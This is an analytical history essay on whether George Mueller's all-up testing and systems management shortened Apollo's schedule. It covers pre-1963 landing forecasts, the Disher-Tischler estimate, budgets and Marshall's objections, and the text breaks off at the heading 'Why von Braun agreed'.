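# All-up testing and systems management in Apollo: how far management choices shortened the schedule

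## What is all-up testing, and what did Apollo have to build?

All-up testing means flying a complete rocket on its first test flight, with every stage live and a real spacecraft on top. Previously, engineers usually flew a new first stage with dummy upper stages, then replaced the dummies with live stages over several flights. In autumn 1963 George Mueller, the new head of human spaceflight at NASA, ordered all-up testing for the Saturn V, the rocket that would carry astronauts to the Moon. He and Samuel Phillips, an Air Force general, also introduced NASA to systems management, the Air Force's methods for running very large development projects.

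Both changes came in the middle of Project Apollo. President John F. Kennedy asked Congress on 25 May 1961 to commit the country to a crewed Moon landing "before this decade is out". Apollo landed two astronauts on the Moon on 20 July 1969, about 98 months after his request and a little over five months before the deadline. Robert Seamans, NASA's general manager for most of that period, wrote in *Project Apollo* (2005) that the program would not have succeeded without Mueller's direction. Seamans knew the program as well as anyone, but he had also proposed Mueller for the job and backed the new test plan, so his claim needs checking against what the program had to build and how long each part took.

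### The spacecraft and the rockets

NASA's choice of lunar orbit rendezvous, announced on 11 July 1962, determined what hardware Apollo needed. In this plan, one Saturn V rocket sends two joined spacecraft to the Moon. In lunar orbit, the smaller one separates, lands with two of the three astronauts, then climbs back up and docks with the larger one. The crew then abandons the smaller craft and goes home in the larger one. The alternatives were to assemble a much heavier craft in Earth orbit from two launches and land it on the Moon, or to build a bigger rocket, the Nova. According to *Stages to Saturn* (Bilstein, 1980), the rocket engineers at Huntsville, Alabama, came to support lunar orbit rendezvous mainly because it gave the best chance of a landing within the decade.

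The larger spacecraft has two parts. The command module is the cabin and the only part that returns to the ground. The service module is a cylinder behind it that holds the propulsion for steering and changing speed, according to NASA's *Report of Apollo 204 Review Board*. Engineers usually call the pair the command and service module, and North American Aviation built it. Grumman built the lander, called the lunar module, which has one stage for descent and another for ascent. During launch, the lunar module rides inside an adapter below the service module, and an escape rocket above the command module can pull the cabin clear of a failing booster.

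NASA developed three rockets to get these craft into space, each borrowing from the one before.

| Rocket | First stage | Second stage | Third stage | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturn I | S-I, eight H-1 engines | S-IV, six RL-10 engines (live from the fifth flight) | none | proving clustered engines and hydrogen fuel |
| Saturn IB | S-IB, eight improved H-1 engines | S-IVB, one J-2 engine | none | testing Apollo craft in Earth orbit |
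| Saturn V | S-IC, five F-1 engines | S-II, five J-2 engines | S-IVB, one J-2 engine | flights to the Moon |

The Saturn V was much larger than the Saturn IB. One of its F-1 engines had nearly as much thrust as the Saturn IB's whole eight-engine first stage, and the rocket with its spacecraft stood 363 feet (about 110 metres) tall. The S-IC and S-II stages burned out in turn and fell away. The S-IVB finished the climb to Earth orbit, shut down, and later had to restart to push the spacecraft toward the Moon. The instrument unit above the S-IVB held the guidance equipment for the whole rocket.

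The Saturn IB also used the S-IVB and the instrument unit, in nearly the same form. NASA planned this so that the smaller rocket could test part of the Saturn V before the larger rocket was ready. Although the first Saturn V flight was an all-up test, not every part was new. Versions of its third stage and guidance system had already flown on Saturn IBs, and the main unknowns were the two lower stages.

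### Why a rocket gets a different kind of test

An aircraft maker can fly a prototype gently, inspect it after landing, fix any faults and fly it again. Bilstein points out that an airplane goes through hundreds or even thousands of hours of such flying before it enters service, whereas every component on an Apollo-Saturn launch was making its first and last flight. Most of the rocket ended up in the ocean or burned on re-entry. Engineers had to judge how a part had behaved from radioed measurements alone, and the next flight used a different rocket, however similar.

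This makes it very hard to prove reliability by flying. Man-rating means showing that a rocket is safe enough to carry a crew. Seamans quotes a 1962 planning study by Nicholas Golovin and Lawrence Kavanau, which estimated that man-rating a Saturn I or a Saturn V would take two to three years of flight tests and about 25 to 60 launches. Seamans adds that the cost alone ruled this out.

If every flight has the same chance of success and flights do not affect one another, it takes 59 successes in a row to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the chance of success is above 95 percent. Two successes in a row show only that it is above about 22 percent. NASA put a crew on the third Saturn V. The two earlier flights could not have justified that by themselves, so most of the confidence had to come from work on the ground.

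On the ground, engineers could bolt a stage to a test stand, fire it, inspect it and fire it again. The Huntsville team began by firing two of the Saturn I first stage's eight engines for eight seconds. It fired all eight on 29 April 1960, again for eight seconds, and by mid-June was running the stage at full power for more than two minutes. These firings showed that the heat-shield curtains around the engines were weak, and the designers replaced the curtains before launch. For the Saturn V, Huntsville had a stand 129 metres high where engineers used heavy machinery to shake the entire stack, including the spacecraft, and find out how it would bend and vibrate in flight.

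Some conditions exist only in flight, though. No test stand can keep a tank of liquid hydrogen weightless for an hour, and the S-IVB could not restart unless its propellants settled at the bottom of their tanks. In July 1966 NASA put an S-IVB into orbit with television cameras inside the hydrogen tank, largely to see how the liquid behaved. The dispute over all-up testing was about flights like this one. Both sides assumed that each stage would first be tested on the ground.

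### Step by step, or all at once

In step-by-step testing, engineers first fly a new rocket with dummy upper stages, then add one live stage at a time. Wernher von Braun, who led the rocket team at Huntsville, wrote in *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon* that old rocketeers had learned the hard way not to introduce more than one major change between flights. If a flight fails, engineers have only one new thing to suspect, and they don't lose the expensive upper stages. After the first launch of the Redstone, an Army missile, his team launched 36 more test vehicles before declaring it operational in 1958. The team flew the first stage of the Saturn I four times with inert upper stages. All four flights succeeded, and Seamans came to regard them as a slow way to use a working rocket.

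The same custom might have meant four Saturn V flights: one for the S-IC alone, one with the S-II added, one with all three stages, and one with the Apollo spacecraft on top. All-up testing combines these in the first flight. Mueller (1963), in *Revised Manned Space Flight Schedule*, asked for "all live stages" and complete spacecraft on both the first Saturn IB and the first Saturn V. He wanted less of what he called dead-end testing, meaning tests of parts that would not fly operationally without major modification. A Saturn V with a dummy second stage is an example, since no Moon mission would use that vehicle.

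A successful all-up flight yields information about every stage at once, but a failure may destroy the upper stages before they are tested. Whether all-up testing saves time depends on how likely early failures are and how long it takes to recover from them.

### Managing the work

The other half of Mueller's program concerned paperwork and authority. In his foreword to Bilstein's history, William Lucas, a later director of the Huntsville center, cites an estimate that about 20,000 private firms and 300,000 people took part in developing Apollo and its Saturn rockets. Boeing built the S-IC, North American the S-II, Douglas the S-IVB and IBM the instrument unit. None could finish a design without knowing what the others were doing, and the others kept making changes.

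Systems management is the set of methods the Air Force, and then NASA, used to run a development of this kind through a central program office, formal reviews and controlled documents. The program office has authority over the cost, schedule and technical content of one program, across all the centers and contractors that work on it. NASA (2013), in a review of the historian Stephen Johnson's book *The Secret of Apollo*, names configuration control and the Program Evaluation and Review Technique (PERT) among the tools that Phillips brought with him. PERT is a way of charting which tasks must wait for which others. Lichtgarn, reviewing the same book, writes that Mueller placed dozens of Air Force managers in NASA under Phillips.

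Configuration management, which includes configuration control, means recording the approved design exactly and allowing a change only after someone has reviewed its effects on other parts, cost and schedule. The approved version is called the baseline. NASA's *Apollo Configuration Management Manual* (1970), a revision of one that Phillips issued in May 1964, treats the baseline as the starting point for every later change. Anyone can therefore work out the design on a given date by adding the changes approved by then to the original baseline. NASA's current engineering guidance defines the term in much the same way.

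The need is clearest where hardware from two organisations has to fit together. *Moonport*, a history of the launch site, gives the example of the command module, which belonged to the center in Houston, and the movable service tower at the launch pad, which belonged to the center in Florida. An engineer in Houston who moved a hatch or a connector could leave technicians in Florida with a platform in the wrong place. A board that had to approve the change first would catch this, but it would also add some delay to every change, including the harmless ones.

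### Who held which post

James Webb became NASA's Administrator on 14 February 1961. He was a lawyer who had headed the federal Bureau of the Budget, and he dealt with the White House and Congress. Seamans, an engineer, served under him as Associate Administrator, in effect the general manager. Seamans had held that post since September 1960 and stayed at NASA until January 1968.

D. Brainerd Holmes, who came from the electronics company RCA, headed the Office of Manned Space Flight, which ran Apollo. He resigned on 12 June 1963 after falling out with Webb. Mueller succeeded him, taking the oath on 23 July and starting work on 3 September. Mueller had worked on Air Force missiles at Space Technology Laboratories, a contractor in California. Phillips, who became director of the Apollo program under Mueller, had managed the Air Force's Minuteman missile.

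Von Braun directed the Marshall Space Flight Center in Huntsville, which was responsible for all three Saturn rockets. He had led German rocket development during the Second World War, and many of his senior staff had worked with him since then. Robert Gilruth's Manned Spacecraft Center in Houston was responsible for the spacecraft and the astronauts, and Kurt Debus ran the launch site in Florida, which later became the Kennedy Space Center.

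### The 98 months

The table counts months from Kennedy's speech, rounded to the nearest month. NASA numbered Saturn IB flights from 201 and Saturn V flights from 501, and gave Apollo names to most of them.

| Date | Event | Month |
|---|---|---|
| 25 May 1961 | Kennedy sets the goal | 0 |
| 25 January 1962 | NASA approves development of the Saturn V | 8 |
| 11 July 1962 | NASA announces lunar orbit rendezvous | 14 |
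| 3 September 1963 | Mueller takes up his post | 27 |
| 31 October 1963 | Mueller's all-up schedule | 29 |
| 26 February 1966 | First Saturn IB flies, without a crew | 57 |
| 27 January 1967 | Fire during a ground test kills three astronauts | 68 |
| 9 November 1967 | First Saturn V flies, without a crew (Apollo 4) | 77 |
| 22 January 1968 | First lunar module flies, without a crew (Apollo 5) | 80 |
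| 11 October 1968 | First crew flies, on a Saturn IB (Apollo 7) | 89 |
| December 1968 | First crew on a Saturn V, around the Moon (Apollo 8) | 91 |
| 20 July 1969 | Landing (Apollo 11) | 98 |

More than a quarter of the time before the landing had passed when Mueller arrived, and by then NASA had chosen the rocket, the route and the main contractors. Another 50 months passed before a Saturn V flew. The landing came 20 months after that, and the effect of all-up testing is easiest to see in those 20 months. But the time that a longer series of flights would have added to them overstates what the method saved, because a team willing to launch a live first stage with dummy upper stages can start flying sooner, without waiting for the second stage.

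A faster method also helps only if it speeds up work on the critical path, the longest chain of dependent tasks, which sets the earliest possible finish. If the lunar module was going to be late anyway, finishing the rocket sooner would have saved no time. Schedule compression means reaching the same goal earlier, so it has to be measured against either the previous plan or what NASA could realistically have done instead. Webb, Mueller and Phillips could change how the work was divided, tested and approved, but they had much less control over what Congress would pay or how long it took to make an F-1 engine burn steadily. The question is which parts of the 98 months different management could have changed.

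## What landing dates did NASA expect before Mueller, and what did it think set them?

To judge whether Mueller brought the landing forward, we need to know when NASA would have landed without him. Between 1959 and 1963, planners forecast dates ranging from late 1966 to late 1971. They often moved the date because they expected more or less money, rather than because of new technical findings about rockets.

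### From "beyond 1970" to 1967

NASA's *Minutes of Meeting of Research Steering Committee on Manned Space Flight* (1959) show that George Low, who ran human spaceflight at headquarters, recommended a Moon landing as the agency's long-range goal two years before Kennedy's speech. He thought it would be easier to sell than the alternatives. NASA's ten-year plan of December 1959 put the landing "beyond 1970", according to the historian John Logsdon in *Project Apollo: Americans to the Moon*.

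On 7 February 1961, a working group under Low estimated that a landing would be possible between 1968 and 1971 and would cost $7 billion. The group believed that it would take a great deal of engineering but no invention or breakthrough. On 12 April, the Soviet Union put Yuri Gagarin into orbit, and Kennedy asked for a space goal that the United States could reach first. NASA replied on 22 April that an accelerated effort might allow a first attempt in 1967. Von Braun suggested 1967 or 1968, given "an all-out crash program". The technology can have changed little in the ten weeks since Low's report, but the planners could now assume that the country would pay for speed. The actual landing came in 1969, within the range Low's group gave before anyone had promised a date, but later than the other two estimates.

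The money did start to arrive. Fiscal 1962 began in July 1961, five weeks after Kennedy's speech. *Appendix 5 Funding* shows that NASA had asked for $72.1 million for Apollo for that fiscal year and the Bureau of the Budget had cut this to $29.5 million, but Congress appropriated $160 million. Even so, Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, complained in November 1961 that none of the crucial hardware had got past the study phase. NASA had still not chosen a rocket or a route to the Moon, and it could not buy much hardware until it did.

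### The price of an earlier date

By October 1962 NASA had made those choices and had a complete schedule, which John Disher, then an assistant director for the spacecraft at headquarters, describes in his foreword to *The Apollo Spacecraft* (Morse and Bays, 1973). Apollo would first carry crews into Earth orbit in 1965, a year after the first flights of Gemini, a two-seat craft for practising rendezvous.

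Kennedy asked whether NASA could land in 1966, a year ahead of its target of late 1967. NASA (1962) replied on 29 October in a letter signed by Webb. He put the chance of meeting any date so far ahead at "no better than fifty-fifty", but called the odds of landing within the decade excellent. He explained that a target date should be difficult but not impossible, because scheduling the work against such a date keeps everyone driving hard. Late 1967 was therefore a deliberately difficult target rather than a forecast, and missing it does not by itself mean that something had gone wrong.

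Webb then estimated the cost of aiming for two earlier dates. With $427 million more early in fiscal 1963, NASA could aim for mid-1967. It would spend the money on more work by the rocket contractors, spacecraft hardware that it had put off buying until the following year, and an earlier Gemini rendezvous. Aiming for late 1966 would take about $900 million more in fiscal 1963 and $800 million more in fiscal 1964, and costs over the next three years would run 10 to 15 percent higher. Webb called this a "crash, high-risk effort". Contractors would work double and triple shifts and develop alternative versions of some components at the same time, in case one failed. They would test all the stages in parallel, and the schedule would leave no room for a significant failure on the ground or in flight.

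The letter also gave the milestones behind each date, which makes it possible to see where the 1962 plan slipped.

| Milestone | Plan for late 1967 | Crash plan for late 1966 | Actual date |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Saturn V flight | April 1966 | September 1965 | November 1967 |
| First crew on a Saturn IB | May 1966 | October 1965 | October 1968 |
| First crew on a Saturn V | June 1967 | June 1966 | December 1968 |
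| Landing | late 1967 | late 1966 | July 1969 |

The first Saturn V flew 19 months late and the landing came 19 to 21 months late, so nearly all of the delay arose before the first Saturn V launch. The first crewed Saturn IB flight was 29 months late. The fire of January 1967 explains only part of that delay, since the flight was already eight months overdue by then.

The 1962 plan allowed about 20 months between the first Saturn V flight and the landing, and Apollo took 20 months. NASA made that plan when it still intended to add live stages one at a time. So all-up testing did not make this interval shorter than NASA had hoped, although it may have kept an over-optimistic plan from slipping further.

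Two weeks after Webb's letter, on 13 November, Bureau of the Budget director David Bell (1962) compared four programs Kennedy could choose from in *Memorandum for the President*. His totals are larger than Webb's because they also cover salaries at the NASA centers. The table gives his figures in billions of dollars by fiscal year.

| Alternative | Target date | 1963 | 1964 | 1965 | 1966 | 1967 | Bell's view |
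|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | late 1967 | 2.7 | 4.6 | 3.4 | 2.6 | 1.8 | probably the most appropriate |
| 2 | mid-1967 | 3.1 | 4.6 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 | needs Congress to let NASA spend before it votes the money |
| 3 | late 1966 | 3.6 | 5.4 | 3.9 | 3.0 | 1.0 | too little assurance of an earlier landing |
| 4 | late 1968 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 3.5 | 2.7 | 2.1 | about the least that could still meet the deadline |

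Bell warned that these dates were planning targets and that, based on past experience, NASA must expect delays of as much as a year. With a one-year delay, astronauts would land in late 1969 under alternative 4. He saw little reason for a crash program, because American intelligence had no evidence that the Soviet Union was building a rocket large enough for a lunar landing.

Alternatives 1 and 2 both total $15.1 billion over the five years. On these estimates, landing six months earlier would cost nothing extra, provided that NASA got some of the money sooner. The crash program totals $16.9 billion, so landing another six months earlier would cost an extra $1.8 billion.

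### Holmes and the missing $400 million

Holmes, Mueller's predecessor, thought the program was short of money. In 1962 he wanted about $400 million more for the current fiscal year, either from NASA's other programs or from a supplemental appropriation by Congress. Webb refused both. Seamans also refused to support a supplement when Holmes asked him on 9 October. According to *Chariots for Apollo* (Brooks, Grimwood and Swenson, 1979), Seamans judged that the planned funds were enough for a landing in 1967.

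Holmes had apparently already taken his case to Kennedy during the President's tour of NASA sites in September. He was probably the source for a critical article in *Time* in November. According to Logsdon, the editors cut a line in which Holmes called Webb the major stumbling block to reaching the Moon.

Kennedy called both men to the White House on 21 November. He told Webb that the landing was NASA's top priority and that other programs could slip by six or nine months without harm. "I'm not that interested in space," he said, explaining that only beating the Russians justified such spending. Webb insisted that the goal should be leadership in every part of space. In a letter nine days later, he advised against taking the $400 million from science and technology programs. His officials also feared that asking Congress for supplemental funding would put later budgets at risk.

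Kennedy didn't overrule Webb, but he asked Wiesner to look at the question again. Wiesner reported in January 1963 that about $100 million could have "a very important effect on the schedule" if it came soon, and that NASA should spend it on getting the Saturn V ready in time. Kennedy seems to have accepted Webb's position in the end, and Holmes resigned in June.

NASA estimated that the money Holmes wanted would have saved about six months, assuming it was spent on the critical path. Brooks, Grimwood and Swenson doubt that money was the main concern in late 1962. NASA had only just chosen a contractor for the lunar module, and they describe the lander as the part that might set the landing date.

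### The 1971 estimate

Soon after he arrived in September 1963, Mueller asked two NASA engineers, Disher and Del Tischler, to spend two weeks working out when Apollo would really land. Logsdon describes them as not directly involved in Apollo, but this is hard to reconcile with the job Disher says he held a year earlier. Disher, at least, knew the program from the inside.

Disher and Tischler (1963), in *Apollo Cost and Schedule Evaluation*, briefed Mueller on 28 September. They had looked for the earliest date for a first landing attempt that they could give with about 50 percent confidence, and they worked under these ground rules:

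- NASA would make no basic change in its technical concept or approach.
- Staff numbers would stay at the fiscal 1965 level, and buying parts would take the normal time.
- Funding would follow existing guidelines in fiscal 1964 and 1965. From fiscal 1966 it could not exceed $3 billion a year for research and development, including work on an "advanced program".
- Apollo would keep its DX rating, the government's highest priority for scarce resources.
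- NASA would have to schedule two flights for every mission it wanted to accomplish.
- Crews would fly at most four times a year.

On these rules, the first landing attempt would come in about late 1971, after roughly $24 billion of direct research and development. Disher and Tischler concluded that NASA was unlikely to land within the decade at an acceptable risk. They had hoped to give a date with 90 percent confidence, but found that the program had not made enough progress to support one. They thought it unrealistic to expect a landing attempt on one of the first crewed Saturn Vs, given the likely technical problems. They favoured cancelling the crewed Saturn I flights because the spacecraft was running late and the Saturn I was drawing resources away from the larger rockets. Mueller cancelled those flights within weeks.

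Two of the study's ground rules add a lot of time by themselves. Apollo went from its first crewed flight to the landing in nine months, with five missions flown once each. Under the study's rules, the first four missions would have taken eight flights, and the landing attempt would have been the ninth. At four flights a year, the ninth flight comes two years after the first. If crews had started flying in October 1968, as they did, the attempt would have fallen in October 1970. The rules would have delayed the landing by 15 months, about half of the gap between July 1969 and late 1971, even if all the hardware had been ready when it actually was. Disher and Tischler may have had a different series of missions in mind, so the calculation shows only how much such rules can matter.

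The rule of two flights per mission was understandable. Disher recalls in his foreword that people once considered a 50 percent launch success rate exceptional. But by September 1963 the Saturn I had flown four times without a failure, and a planner could reasonably have started to expect a higher rate.

Money was the other constraint. Disher and Tischler estimated that NASA could land one to two years earlier with an extra $400 million to $700 million in fiscal 1965 and $700 million to $1.1 billion in each of the next two years. They expected the total cost to fall, which is plausible because the increases add up to between $1.8 billion and $2.9 billion, while each year saved would avoid up to $3 billion of spending. But even saving two years would only have brought the first landing attempt forward to late 1969. By their estimate, more money might just have met Kennedy's deadline, but it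 would have left no time for another attempt if the first failed.

The briefing pages that NASA has published do not include the one-in-ten odds of a landing before 1970 that retellings often attribute to the study. Those odds would be compatible with an even chance of a landing by late 1971, but they can't be calculated from it because the pages do not show how widely the estimates were spread.

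Mueller took the two engineers to repeat the briefing for Seamans, who found it "unsatisfactory". The NASA historian Eugene Emme wrote in a handwritten note dated August 1976, 13 years later, that Seamans asked for all copies to be "withdrawn". According to some accounts, Seamans also suggested destroying them. NASA's official schedule was at least three years more optimistic than the briefing, which gave the agency a motive to keep the briefing private.

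### What Apollo had to spend

A Bureau of the Budget draft of 29 November 1963 puts NASA's official date for the first landing attempts at late 1968, a year later than Webb's target. Mueller had already proposed his revised flight schedule by then, so the date may partly reflect his changes, but a smaller budget is a simpler explanation. Webb's target of late 1967 had assumed $6.2 billion for NASA in fiscal 1964, including about $4.6 billion for the landing program. The draft puts the likely amounts at $5.1 billion and $3.9 billion. The second figure is close to the $3.7 billion in Bell's alternative 4, which also had a target of late 1968.

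The Bureau's staff also considered delaying the landing by another year or two. They estimated that this would save $100 million to $200 million in fiscal 1965 but add at least $200 million to the program's total cost, because NASA would have to pay its engineers and other overheads for longer. Disher and Tischler had used the same reasoning to argue that a faster program would be cheaper.

Brooks, Grimwood and Swenson list the funding Apollo later received. The table gives amounts in millions of dollars and includes the three largest items. The fiscal 1963 figure excludes most rocket work, which NASA budgeted separately at the time.

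| Fiscal year | Apollo total | Command and service modules | Lunar module | Saturn V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 617 | 345 | 123 | listed elsewhere |
| 1964 | 2,244 | 546 | 135 | 763 |
| 1965 | 2,615 | 578 | 243 | 965 |
| 1966 | 2,967 | 615 | 311 | 1,177 |
| 1967 | 2,916 | 560 | 473 | 1,136 |
| 1968 | 2,556 | 455 | 400 | 999 |
| 1969 | 2,025 | 346 | 326 | 534 |

Apollo's annual spending never exceeded the $3 billion ceiling that Disher and Tischler had assumed. It peaked in fiscal 1966, $33 million below the ceiling. Their ceiling also had to cover the advanced program and perhaps Gemini, so spending on the same basis may have been slightly over $3 billion in that one year, still far below the $3.7 billion to $4.1 billion they thought an earlier landing would need. Apollo landed more than two years before their date without the extra money they had asked for.

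Apollo also cost less than the study projected. It received about $4.9 billion across fiscal 1964 and 1965, and six more years at the ceiling would have added $18 billion. With the spending before 1964, that comes to about $24 billion, so the study's total seems to reflect spending up to the limit every year until 1971. Apollo's actual budgets through fiscal 1969 add up to about $16 billion, or somewhat more with the early rocket work.

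Spending on the lunar module peaked in fiscal 1967, a year after spending on the Saturn V and the command and service modules. This fits the view that the lander was furthest behind, though a budget can't show whether late funding delayed the lander or the lander's delays pushed spending later.

The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* concludes from the rise and fall of these budgets that Apollo "had the money it needed when it needed it". That is fair for the landing that took place, but it doesn't rule out that faster funding could have produced an earlier one. Bell's preferred plan had spending peak in fiscal 1964, but it actually peaked in fiscal 1966. Holmes, Wiesner, and Disher and Tischler all believed that more money in the early years would have saved time, but NASA didn't get that money, so their belief was never tested.

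Mueller later gave a different reason for the late dates. In *Interview Transcript*, Mueller (1998) recalled that anyone who looked at the schedule could see that the test program planned at Huntsville would not land astronauts within the decade. He also remembered the main NASA centers as barely talking to each other. He was speaking 35 years later about a problem he was famous for solving. The surviving conclusions of the 1963 study do not mention stage-by-stage testing. But Disher and Tischler, unlike Mueller, had to work under a rule against basic changes in NASA's approach.

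## What did Mueller order in 1963, and how did von Braun's team respond?

Five weeks after Disher and Tischler told him that Apollo would probably miss its deadline, Mueller ordered a change of approach that their ground rules had excluded. He wanted the first Saturn V to fly with live upper stages. He also replaced NASA's launch dates and reduced the number of successful flights required before a crewed flight. Most of von Braun's senior engineers thought the change was a mistake, but von Braun accepted it within a week.

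### The last week of October

Mueller started with the Saturn I. According to Morse and Bays, he wrote to Webb on 26 October proposing to move the first Apollo crews from the Saturn I to the Saturn IB, and Webb agreed two days later. On 30 October NASA announced that it had cancelled four crewed Saturn I flights. According to *Moonport*, it also dropped the last six of the 16 planned Saturn I rockets. Bellcomm, a company that AT&T had set up to give NASA headquarters engineering advice, also recommended the switch to the Saturn IB and wanted every Saturn IB to carry an operational spacecraft.

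The cancellation delayed the first Apollo crew by well over a year. Wiesner's report of January 1963, reprinted in NASA's *Exploring the Unknown*, gave February 1965 as the date for the first crewed flight, on a Saturn I. Under the new plan, no crew could fly before the third Saturn IB, in July 1966. But the cancelled flights, which Disher and Tischler had also wanted to drop, would have used a second stage that no later Saturn used.

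On 29 October, Mueller explained his approach to the Management Council, his monthly meeting with the center directors. He asked for less dead-end testing and more all-up flights. He also wanted contractors to deliver complete systems to the launch site, so that technicians there would do less rebuilding, and he wanted every schedule to give both a delivery date and a launch date.

Low signed the memorandum to the three centers on Mueller's behalf. It is dated 31 October and went out by teletype on 1 November. The same day, a reorganisation of NASA put the centers under Mueller; their directors had previously answered to Seamans for general operations. Mueller recalled in 1998 that he had discussed such a change with Webb before joining NASA. The memorandum was worded as a proposal and asked for comments by 11 November, but it came from von Braun's new boss, who wanted an official schedule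 by 25 November.

### How much did the budget matter?

Mueller attributed the changes to "recent schedule and budget reviews". Webb later gave a more dramatic account, which Bilstein quotes. NASA had originally asked for $5.75 billion. After Kennedy's assassination, Congress pressed President Johnson to cut spending, and an influential senator threatened to vote against Johnson's tax bill unless NASA's next budget was under $5 billion. Webb said NASA re-evaluated its whole program in these circumstances and turned to all-up testing.

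Johnson's budget problems probably explain why NASA kept to the new plan, but they can't explain why Mueller proposed it, because Kennedy died on 22 November, three weeks after the teletype. Money was already tight in October, though. After Webb met the Secretary of Defense and Kennedy's national security adviser on 8 October, a resulting Bureau of the Budget draft considered delaying the landing and looked for the minimum program that would meet the country's goals in space. Mueller also remembered that Congress was asking whether Apollo was worth funding when he arrived.

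### The old schedule and the new one

Mueller inherited a flight plan from Holmes, which Bilstein describes. The table sets its dates beside those in Mueller's memorandum.

| Flight | Holmes plan | Mueller's schedule |
|---|---|---|
| First Saturn IB | August 1965, both stages live, Saturn I guidance | January 1966, both stages live, complete spacecraft |
| Second Saturn IB | late 1965, same arrangement | April 1966, same arrangement |
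| First Saturn V | March 1966, only the first stage live | January 1967, all stages live, complete spacecraft |
| Second Saturn V | July 1966, first two stages live | April 1967, same arrangement as the first |

The all-up schedule put the first Saturn V launch ten months later than the March 1966 date Holmes had planned. Holmes's launch needed only a working first stage and a prototype instrument unit. Mueller also wanted dates with "a good probability of being met or exceeded", so some of the delay came from replacing hopeful dates with more realistic ones.

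Bilstein gives the Holmes plan only through the second Saturn V launch. If Marshall had kept launching every four months, it would have flown three live stages in November 1966 and added the spacecraft in March 1967. Mueller scheduled his first flight between those dates. He therefore planned to fly a complete Saturn V on the first launch instead of the fourth, but not much sooner than under the old plan. Comparing the dates doesn't show how much time this would save, because Marshall probably couldn't have met the Holmes dates anyway.

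Mueller also wanted the first two Saturn Vs to test the spacecraft's heat shield by sending the spacecraft back into the atmosphere at the speed of a return from the Moon. A rocket with dummy stages could not do this. In a second memorandum, on 18 November, he explained that using the first Saturn V for this test would save money. He also asked that early flights use the same subsystems as the lunar missions. He accepted that the lunar module might miss the first Saturn IB flights, but wanted it included as soon as possible.

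All-up testing was a smaller change for the Saturn IB than it may sound, because Holmes had already planned to fly both stages live on the first launch, even though the S-IVB was new. Marshall therefore did not always insist on dummy stages. The Saturn IB's first stage, unlike the Saturn V's, was an improved version of one that had flown.

### Two dates for the first crew

Mueller's memorandum used two assumptions about when astronauts would fly. Mission planners were to assume that a crew could fly on the third rocket of each type, after two successful flights. The official schedule, however, would show the first crew on the seventh and label the flights just before it "man-rating" flights.

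| Rocket | Latest delivery of the rocket | Official launch | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-203 | February 1966 | July 1966 | earliest crew on a Saturn IB |
| SA-207 | November 1966 | April 1967 | official first crew on a Saturn IB |
| SA-501 | June 1966 | January 1967 | first Saturn V |
| SA-503 | January 1967 | July 1967 | earliest crew on a Saturn V |
| SA-507 | October 1967 | April 1968 | official first crew on a Saturn V |

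If the first two Saturn Vs worked, NASA could put a crew on SA-503, nine months before the official date for a crewed flight. If one failed, the next rocket could fly without a crew without delaying the official date. Each Saturn V also had to reach Florida six or seven months before its official launch, which Mueller noted would let flights take place several months early.

The memorandum gives no landing date, but its launch dates allow a rough estimate. Apollo landed on its fourth crewed Saturn V flight. With the same sequence of missions, Mueller's schedule would have put the landing on SA-506 in February 1968, if all went well, or on SA-510 in October 1968. The later date matches the late-1968 landing attempts that the Bureau of the Budget listed in November 1963.

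The early delivery dates kept up some of the pressure that Webb had wanted from a difficult target, but the official launch dates allowed for failures. Mueller soon added the optimistic dates to the official schedule. Morse and Bays show that by 31 December it listed both SA-503 in the third quarter of 1967 and SA-507 in the second quarter of 1968 as possibilities for the first crewed Saturn V.

### An Air Force method

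Mueller had seen all-up testing work on missiles. At Space Technology Laboratories he had led technical work for several Air Force programs, including the Thor, Atlas, Titan and Minuteman. The Minuteman, a three-stage solid-fuel missile, first flew on 1 February 1961 and reached a target 4,600 miles away, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Minuteman Turns 40*. Time's *Closing the Gap* reported that this flight fired all three stages and tested a new guidance system, nose cone and steering nozzles in "one bold gamble". Time expected the success to cut months from the test program.

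*Moonport* calls Minuteman the first program to use all-up testing, but Bilstein says that the method began with the Titan II missile and that the Air Force was then writing it into the Minuteman plan. Both could be partly right, since a U.S. Space Force history shows that the same Air Force division began developing the two missiles in the late 1950s. All-up testing may have been in the Titan II's plans first, but the Titan II did not fly until March 1962, 13 months after Minuteman.

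The Titan II also went through all-up testing, and it is a closer comparison for Apollo than the solid-fuel missiles because its two stages burned liquid fuel. But its propellants could stay in the tanks for long periods, while the Saturn V's upper stages used liquid hydrogen, which boils at about −253 °C and which crews had to load shortly before launch.

Air Force testing also included many failures. In August 1961 the first Minuteman launched from an underground silo exploded, and Mueller recalled that the first Thor blew up too. The Air Force still deployed the Thor within two years of starting work on it. An early explosion did not have to ruin a schedule if another missile was nearly ready. But losing a Saturn V would be far more expensive, and Mueller's schedule allowed two or three months between launches.

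### Marshall's case against it

Bilstein writes that the teletype caused an uproar at Huntsville matched only by the dispute over which route to take to the Moon. Von Braun first discussed it with his top staff at lunch on Monday 4 November, and they argued for several days. Robert Young, who ran Marshall's industrial operations, remembered their reaction as "shock and incredulity". Frank Williams, who was close to the discussions, could not remember anyone who thought it was a good idea.

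The engineers had good reasons for caution. They had fired dozens of V-2s before that missile entered service, and many of them had watched early Redstones and Jupiters fail. NASA had once said publicly that it expected half of the first ten Saturn Is to fail. Every Saturn I flight so far had succeeded, but none had carried a live upper stage. SA-5, the first with a live hydrogen stage, was not due to fly until December.

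Hydrogen was a particular worry because the S-II would burn it in five J-2 engines at once. The engines were still at an early stage. Rocketdyne, which built the F-1 and the J-2, shipped its first production F-1 to Huntsville on 31 October, the date on Mueller's memorandum. It first ran the J-2, the upper-stage engine, for the required 500 seconds on 27 November, more than two weeks after Mueller wanted Marshall's answer. Some of the staff also doubted that the instrument unit would be ready.

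Walter Haeussermann, who headed Marshall's guidance laboratory, asked how anyone could estimate the chance that a first stage would work on its first flight. An all-up launch risked three stages and a spacecraft at once, and without such an estimate nobody could judge whether the risk was worth taking.

Arthur Rudolph, Marshall's manager for the Saturn V, was still objecting in December, when Mueller and Seamans visited Huntsville. He showed Seamans models of the Saturn V and a Minuteman, built to the same scale, and explained how much simpler a solid-fuel rocket was than a huge liquid-fuel one. A solid-fuel stage has no pumps to start and no propellant to load on the pad. Seamans saw his point, but Mueller replied "So what?" when Rudolph took him to the same models and repeated the argument.

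### Why von Braun agreed

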